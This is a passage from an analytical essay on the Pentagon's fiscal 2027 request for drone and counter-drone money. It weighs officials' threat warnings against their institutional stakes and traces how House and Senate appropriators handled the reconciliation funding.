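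Pentagon-wide budget requests give a fairer comparison. For fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), officials asked for $3.1 billion to defend against drones and another $13.4 billion to spend on autonomous systems. For fiscal 2027, they sought about $75 billion for the two combined, roughly four and a half times as much.

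Even that may overstate the growth, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend its share. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon had sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Over two years, the fastest schedule the official mentioned, it is $26.8 billion a year. Someone could therefore describe the same request as a 240-fold increase or as no increase at all. Which description is more accurate depends on what the Pentagon requests in later years.

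Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, and the other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters this was because reconciliation money stays available for longer, suits one-time increases, and gives officials flexibility when technology is changing quickly.

The flexibility argument is reasonable, since a drone that looks good in April may be obsolete by the next spring. It is harder to accept that the increase will be one-time. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that Hegseth also called the money a one-time investment, but expected to be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones "this year" and millions in later years. Armed forces use up such drones in training as well as in combat, so replacing them will be a continuing expense.

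Officials put 98% of the money in a bill that might never pass. The other $1 billion was in the regular budget and made up less than 0.1% of it. This is weak evidence that officials doubted the danger was urgent, because the Pentagon also put $43 billion for critical munitions in the same bill, and the shortage of those is well documented. Officials may have hoped that popular items would help the bill pass.

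### The case for the money

General Caine warned in September that American formations would be "hunted by autonomous systems", which he said commanders "have to assume from now on". A planning assumption needs no date, place or enemy, so nobody can show that it was wrong. It may be good advice for commanders, but legislators can't use it to work out how many drones to buy.

Caine's evidence was more specific than his conclusion, but it didn't show that machines are hunting for targets on their own. The drones he described in Ukraine keep steering after jamming cuts the link, but they mostly attack targets that a person has chosen. Harper reported that Caine also said a new Russian recruit at the front may survive as little as 20 to 30 minutes in certain places. Like the stories of Canadian avalanches, this may be true and still be little help in judging the danger to a typical American unit.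 The figure also doesn't separate deaths caused by autonomous drones from those caused by piloted drones, artillery or Russian tactics.

Caine had less to gain from the DAWG request than the people running the office. He asked for a "high-low mix" of expensive and cheap weapons. He also wondered aloud about the future of close air support, an awkward subject with many Air Force officers in the audience.

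Steven Marks, by then a lieutenant general, tied the threat much more closely to his own funding. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* reports that he told an industry conference his "greatest concern" was DAWG losing momentum if it didn't get "something" from the 2027 budget. He said he was worried because of what he had seen in Ukraine and the war with Iran. An enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, he said, which puts the United States on "the losing end of that cost imposition curve".

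In his example, an attacker could buy 20,000 of the $100,000 drones for the price of the ship, so the attack would cost no more than the ship even if only one drone in 20,000 destroyed it. In practice, a hit is more likely to damage a large ship than to sink it, and the attacker has to get the drones within range. The example is still a good argument for defending ships against drones, but it is a weaker one for buying American attack drones, because destroying a drone's launcher or crew does little if the enemy can replace them cheaply.

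Admiral Cooper of Central Command had argued earlier in the year that the United States had reversed the cost advantage of Iranian drones. He and Marks may both have been right, since the cost of shooting down a Shahed over land differs from the cost of protecting a ship. But each officer's account suited his job, because Cooper was responsible for defending American bases and Marks was asking for money.

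Some independent experts accepted that the threat was real. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions. His center takes donations from defense contractors, but outsiders can check a claim about destroyed radars with satellite images. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the budget with Hurst, pointed to Ukraine's well-documented use of large numbers of low-cost drones to fight other drones.

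The other services' silence is much weaker support. Reconciliation money would have come on top of the regular budget, so the Army, Navy and Air Force had little to lose from DAWG's request. They therefore had less reason to look for flaws in it than the Army and Navy had during the missile gap dispute.

The difficulty for dissenting experts was a lack of detail. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said in April that he would first look for "a better description of what specifically" DAWG would buy. Marks later told the conference that all of the office's systems were classified. An analyst who doesn't know what a drone is supposed to do can't judge whether it would work or whether a cheaper one would do as well.

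The Pentagon had changed its case for drones since Replicator. In 2023 Hicks stressed China's advantage in numbers, although officials also drew lessons from Ukraine. By 2026 officials relied mainly on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The new evidence was real, and the Pentagon also changed what it planned to buy, putting more emphasis on software that can run on many kinds of drone. Both facts weaken the suspicion that it had found a new threat to justify an old purchase.

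Marks gave one of the more convincing arguments for that change. He had visited a special forces unit in Alabama that was using six to eight different drone systems, each requiring its own skills, and he wanted to standardize on one or two. This is a specific fault in his own side's forces, and the unit's training records could confirm it. It also supports giving DAWG the power to set standards, but fixing it might cost far less than $53.6 billion.

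### Where the $53.6 billion would go

Oliverio gives five budget lines, which add up to the full amount.

| Line | Amount | Share | Does it protect troops from enemy drones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% | Indirectly, if they destroy launchers and crews |
| Countering unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | 27% | Yes |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25% | Partly, if it keeps people out of supply convoys |
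| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% | Not by itself |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% | Depends on whom they train, and for what |

Caine's warning directly supports the second line. A formation that expects drone attacks needs radars, jammers, interceptors and cover. The soldiers at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba had asked for such defenses, and a fleet of American attack drones would probably not have saved them.

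Contested logistics means moving supplies where an enemy can attack them. Drones have made this more dangerous, and robotic boats and trucks could make it safer. But the problem is much older than drones, and the label is broad enough to include purchases the services wanted anyway. To judge this budget line, a committee would need to see its items and compare them with what the services requested two or three years earlier.

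The collaborative autonomy budget line pays for software that lets drones work together. Replicator lacked good software of this kind, so the line addresses a known weakness in the American program. The case for funding it doesn't depend much on whether enemy drones are autonomous.

The warning isn't necessarily inflated just because only 27% of the money is for defense against drones. Attack can be a good form of defense, and small attack drones have worked well for Ukraine. An American officer could reasonably want similar weapons whether or not an enemy was using them against American troops. But in that case officials should argue for the money on the grounds that drones are useful weapons, and compare them with artillery, missiles and aircraft that do the same work, rather than rely on Caine's warning.

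The 27% may not be the right figure either, because officials divided the wider request in ways that are hard to reconcile. Hurst listed counter-drone technology in a separate $21 billion group of programs, along with munitions and robotic aircraft that fly beside fighters. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, puts counter-drone spending at $20.6 billion. If the $20.6 billion includes the $14.4 billion, defense makes up a little over a quarter of the roughly $75 billion request, and if it doesn't, nearly half. No one can judge whether the Pentagon was putting protection first without knowing which is correct.

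The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published under the Pentagon's secondary name, the Department of War, gave Congress little help. According to its contents page, "Next-Generation Technology and Autonomy", a category worth $102.5 billion, takes up two pages. A two-page summary can't explain why the right number was $53.6 billion and not, say, $20 billion, though the Pentagon also published fuller budget books.

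### Would the Pentagon give anything up?

In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, seemed to offer stronger evidence. He told the Hudson Institute that if Congress didn't pass the reconciliation bill, the Pentagon would have to decide how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to sacrifice to buy cheap autonomous ones. ("Exquisite" is Pentagon jargon for advanced and expensive.) *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reported the remark as a warning to Congress.

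An institution that gives up something it values to meet a threat probably believes in the threat. If the Air Force offered to cancel 20 fighters to pay for drone defenses, the offer would be hard to explain as salesmanship. Michael's statement was much weaker evidence because it was conditional and he named no weapon. He also didn't run the programs that would lose money, and shifting money toward new technology would make his own office more important.

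Michael may have been sincere, but he could have said the same thing just to put pressure on Congress. Three days earlier, two senior Republican appropriators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, had indicated that they did not expect the reconciliation bill to pass. Officials who want money sometimes threaten to cut something that legislators like, and many members of Congress represent places with factories that build traditional weapons.

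His actions could show which possibility is true. If the reconciliation money never arrives and the Pentagon's next budget cuts named ships or aircraft to pay for drones, his statement will have been a real sign of belief. If the next budget leaves the old programs alone and again puts the drones in a special bill, it will look like a bluff. A real trade would also finally give the services that stood to lose money a reason to examine the drone threat closely.

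### A new command and its advisers

On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander, and would both buy and operate drones. The Pentagon still needs legislation for it and hopes to establish it by October 1, 2027. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead a team called Project Agincourt that is preparing for the command.

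A good argument for the command is that a commander with a budget could be the sponsor that robotic vessels lacked in the Navy, and officers could build careers on fighting with drones. Hegseth also announced new job specialties for this purpose.

But the leaders of a permanent command would always gain from warnings about enemy drones, and they would probably prefer warnings that called for more of their own machines to ones that called for concrete roofs. Congress would need to discount their claims about drones, much as it should have discounted the Air Force's claims about bombers.

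The Senate's defense authorization bill would go further. It permits a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes bills, reports that the body's commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The officer responsible for getting the machines into use would therefore also have a large part in deciding whether they worked. DOT&E, now much smaller, exists to prevent this kind of conflict of interest. The House bill has no such command, according to Federal Budget IQ, so the two chambers must negotiate over whether to include it.

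Some news of industry's role has been easy to misread because Hegseth announced a separate effort, Project Meridian, on the same day. The project is supposed to study the future of warfare and identify technologies the military must master. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich will direct it together, but they don't run the new command.

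Their stakes are still large. Anduril made several of the drones that the Pentagon chose for Replicator. In January, DAWG helped launch a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI submitted one of the successful proposals, and OpenAI took part in two others. A conclusion that helps the members' companies, such as that the military needs enormous numbers of autonomous drones, would be weak evidence, as with the commission that Eric Schmidt led. A recommendation from Musk and Luckey for something that neither of their companies sells would be more informative.

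### What legislators did

At a hearing in the spring, Representative Ken Calvert, the California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force and Space Force leaders that mandatory funding, the money a reconciliation bill provides, "bypasses the annual appropriations process". He said he believed the programs were critical and so deserved full scrutiny, according to MeriTalk. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had no contingency plan.

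In June Betty McCollum, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said she distrusted the process because the Pentagon had taken ten months to tell Congress how it would spend the $150 billion it received through reconciliation the year before (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending—and the Future of Trump’s Battleship*).

Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee had similar complaints. In its report on the spending bill, the committee said the administration had split funding for the F-35 fighter between the regular budget and the reconciliation request. The regular budget supposedly paid for 32 aircraft, but the committee calculated that it would buy only six, because the administration had credited all the savings from a larger contract to the regular budget. The committee called for better justification documents for fiscal 2028, covering each program's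 full funding from all sources.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) records that the committee then gave DAWG the $1 billion in the regular request. The committee left the other $53.6 billion to the reconciliation bill and provided $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force.

The Senate Appropriations Committee produced its draft in November. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objected at length to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. The committee argued that companies won't build factories on the basis of a single payment, and that using one-time funds to start multiyear munitions contracts was "at best, a contradiction in terms". It also found that almost a year after Congress provided the previous year's reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts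 and other obligations.

That last figure is relevant to DAWG because Defense One's commentary had already argued that the office lacked the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to spend $54.6 billion in a year. The five-year limit would ease this problem, but slow spending weakens the claim that the whole amount was urgent.

The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion from the one-time request into its regular bill. The committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes the resulting drone funding, which spreads the money for DAWG and the task force across the services.

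| | Pentagon request | House committee, June | Senate committee, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, regular budget | $1 billion | $1 billion | An additional $3 billion |
| DAWG, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Outside the bill | Outside the bill |
| Counter-drone task force | $580 million for research | $1.4 billion | An additional $2 billion |
| Passive defenses against drones | No separate figure | No separate figure | $500 million |

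The figure of $580 million comes from SOFX, a military news site, and covers only the task force's research account.

If the Senate committee's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion requested, DAWG would get $4 billion, about 7% of the full request but almost 18 times its previous budget. The committee was more generous to Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense program, putting $9.4 billion into the regular bill, more than half of the one-time request. In *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, Lawrence (2026) still described this as a steep cut. The senators may have doubted that DAWG could use more money in a year, or thought its plans were less developed.

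The bill was still a draft on November 19, seven weeks after the fiscal year began. By then, Breaking Defense had reported that the reconciliation bill looked increasingly likely to fail.

### Did Congress test the threat or the accounting?

Most of the public scrutiny was about the accounting. Calvert accepted that the programs were critical. The Senate committee wrote that four increasingly aligned adversaries and changes in technology "expose the shortcomings of our defenses", and it used this threat to argue for larger regular budgets. On the day the Pentagon released its detailed request, Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee posted that the committee had held three briefings or hearings with officials from DAWG, the counter-drone task force and a related drone program, and they called the department's approach "fantastic". All the officials they named worked for programs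 that stood to gain from the request.

Senators may have asked harder questions behind closed doors. But objecting to one-time money does not test whether the threat is real, because the same objection would apply to an imaginary one. If the reconciliation bill fails, DAWG will lose most of its request whether or not Caine and Marks were right. The public would learn nothing about their warnings from that loss, which could leave troops exposed if the warnings were sound.

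Accounting questions can still lead to questions about whether the spending is justified. Once the House committee had detailed figures for the F-35, it could show that 32 aircraft were really six. A detailed list of DAWG's purchases would let legislators check whether the spending matches the threat, and would give rivals something specific to dispute. The House committee had asked for this kind of evidence elsewhere in the same report. It noted that the Navy wanted money for a new battleship before finishing a formal comparison of alternatives, and it drafted a condition barring the Navy from contracting for the first ship until the ship's weapons were mature enough.

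The Senate committee came closest to judging the remedy for drones. It gave DAWG and the counter-drone task force an additional $5 billion, 40% of it for the task force. The $500 million for passive defenses could pay for the simple protection that the soldiers at Port Shuaiba had wanted. Such defenses are useful whether a pilot, a preset course or a computer guides the drone, so the senators didn't need to decide how autonomous the enemy's drones were before paying for them.

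To test the threat itself, a committee could have put a few questions to DAWG and then to an agency with no drones to buy:

- How many attack drones could China, Russia or Iran launch in a day, and how many could each replace in a month?
- What share of them can find a target without a person choosing it, and what wreckage or recordings show this?
- How many American losses would $1 billion prevent if the Pentagon spent it on interceptors, on attack drones, or on shelters?
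- What evidence would lead DAWG to ask for less money next year?

Some of the answers would have to be secret. The committee could still publish whether the agencies agreed.

Congress can punish officials who don't answer. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's authorization bill contains many reporting requirements and restricts travel for some officials until they meet set objectives. Like the penalty in Bendor and colleagues' model, a travel restriction has the advantage of not taking equipment away from soldiers. But it makes officials deliver reports on time, which is easier to enforce than honesty.

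### Who else could check the case

The Congressional Research Service asked better questions about Replicator than most legislators did in public. In its January paper, it asked whether the drones could fly far enough, work in bad weather and do what commanders in the Pacific needed. It also noted that Congress could order a GAO review and use the results of an investigation that the Pentagon's inspector general had announced in July 2024. The service buys no weapons and works for both parties. However, its analysts can't force the Pentagon to hand over secret records, so they could identify the missing evidence but not supply it.

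Congress already requires annual reports and waiver notices on autonomous weapons, which legislators could compare with what DAWG buys. If the Pentagon bought hundreds of thousands of drones but had reviewed only a handful of autonomous weapons, either most of the drones were not autonomous weapons or officials were using a very narrow definition. The reports and notices don't cover enemy weapons, so legislators couldn't use them to confirm Caine's warning.

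Outside critics can compare public claims over time. Harrison can ask what a budget line contains, and the watchdog group POGO can point out when officials cite a new threat to justify the same remedy. These critics have their own commitments, but they are limited more by being unable to see DAWG's systems. Secrecy therefore hurts the Pentagon too, because an outsider who concluded that the drones were worth the money couldn't show it.

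The Pentagon used to have an office whose main job was to make such comparisons. The Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall led from 1973 to 2015, studied how American forces would perform against a rival's, including each side's weaknesses in training, organization and supply. A net assessment of drone warfare would consider how well Chinese drones fly under jamming as well as how many China can build. The office reported to the secretary of defense and had no weapons program to protect.

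In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed, reassigned its staff, and told his deputies to plan a rebuilt version that matched his priorities. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had complained for years that the office wasted money on outside research of little use. Most of its work was secret, so the public could rarely have used it to check a general's testimony. But a secretary who asked the office whether $53.6 billion was the right amount could have gotten an answer from people who had no stake in the money. A rebuilt office could do the same job only if its director were free to tell Hegseth that his drone plan was wrong.
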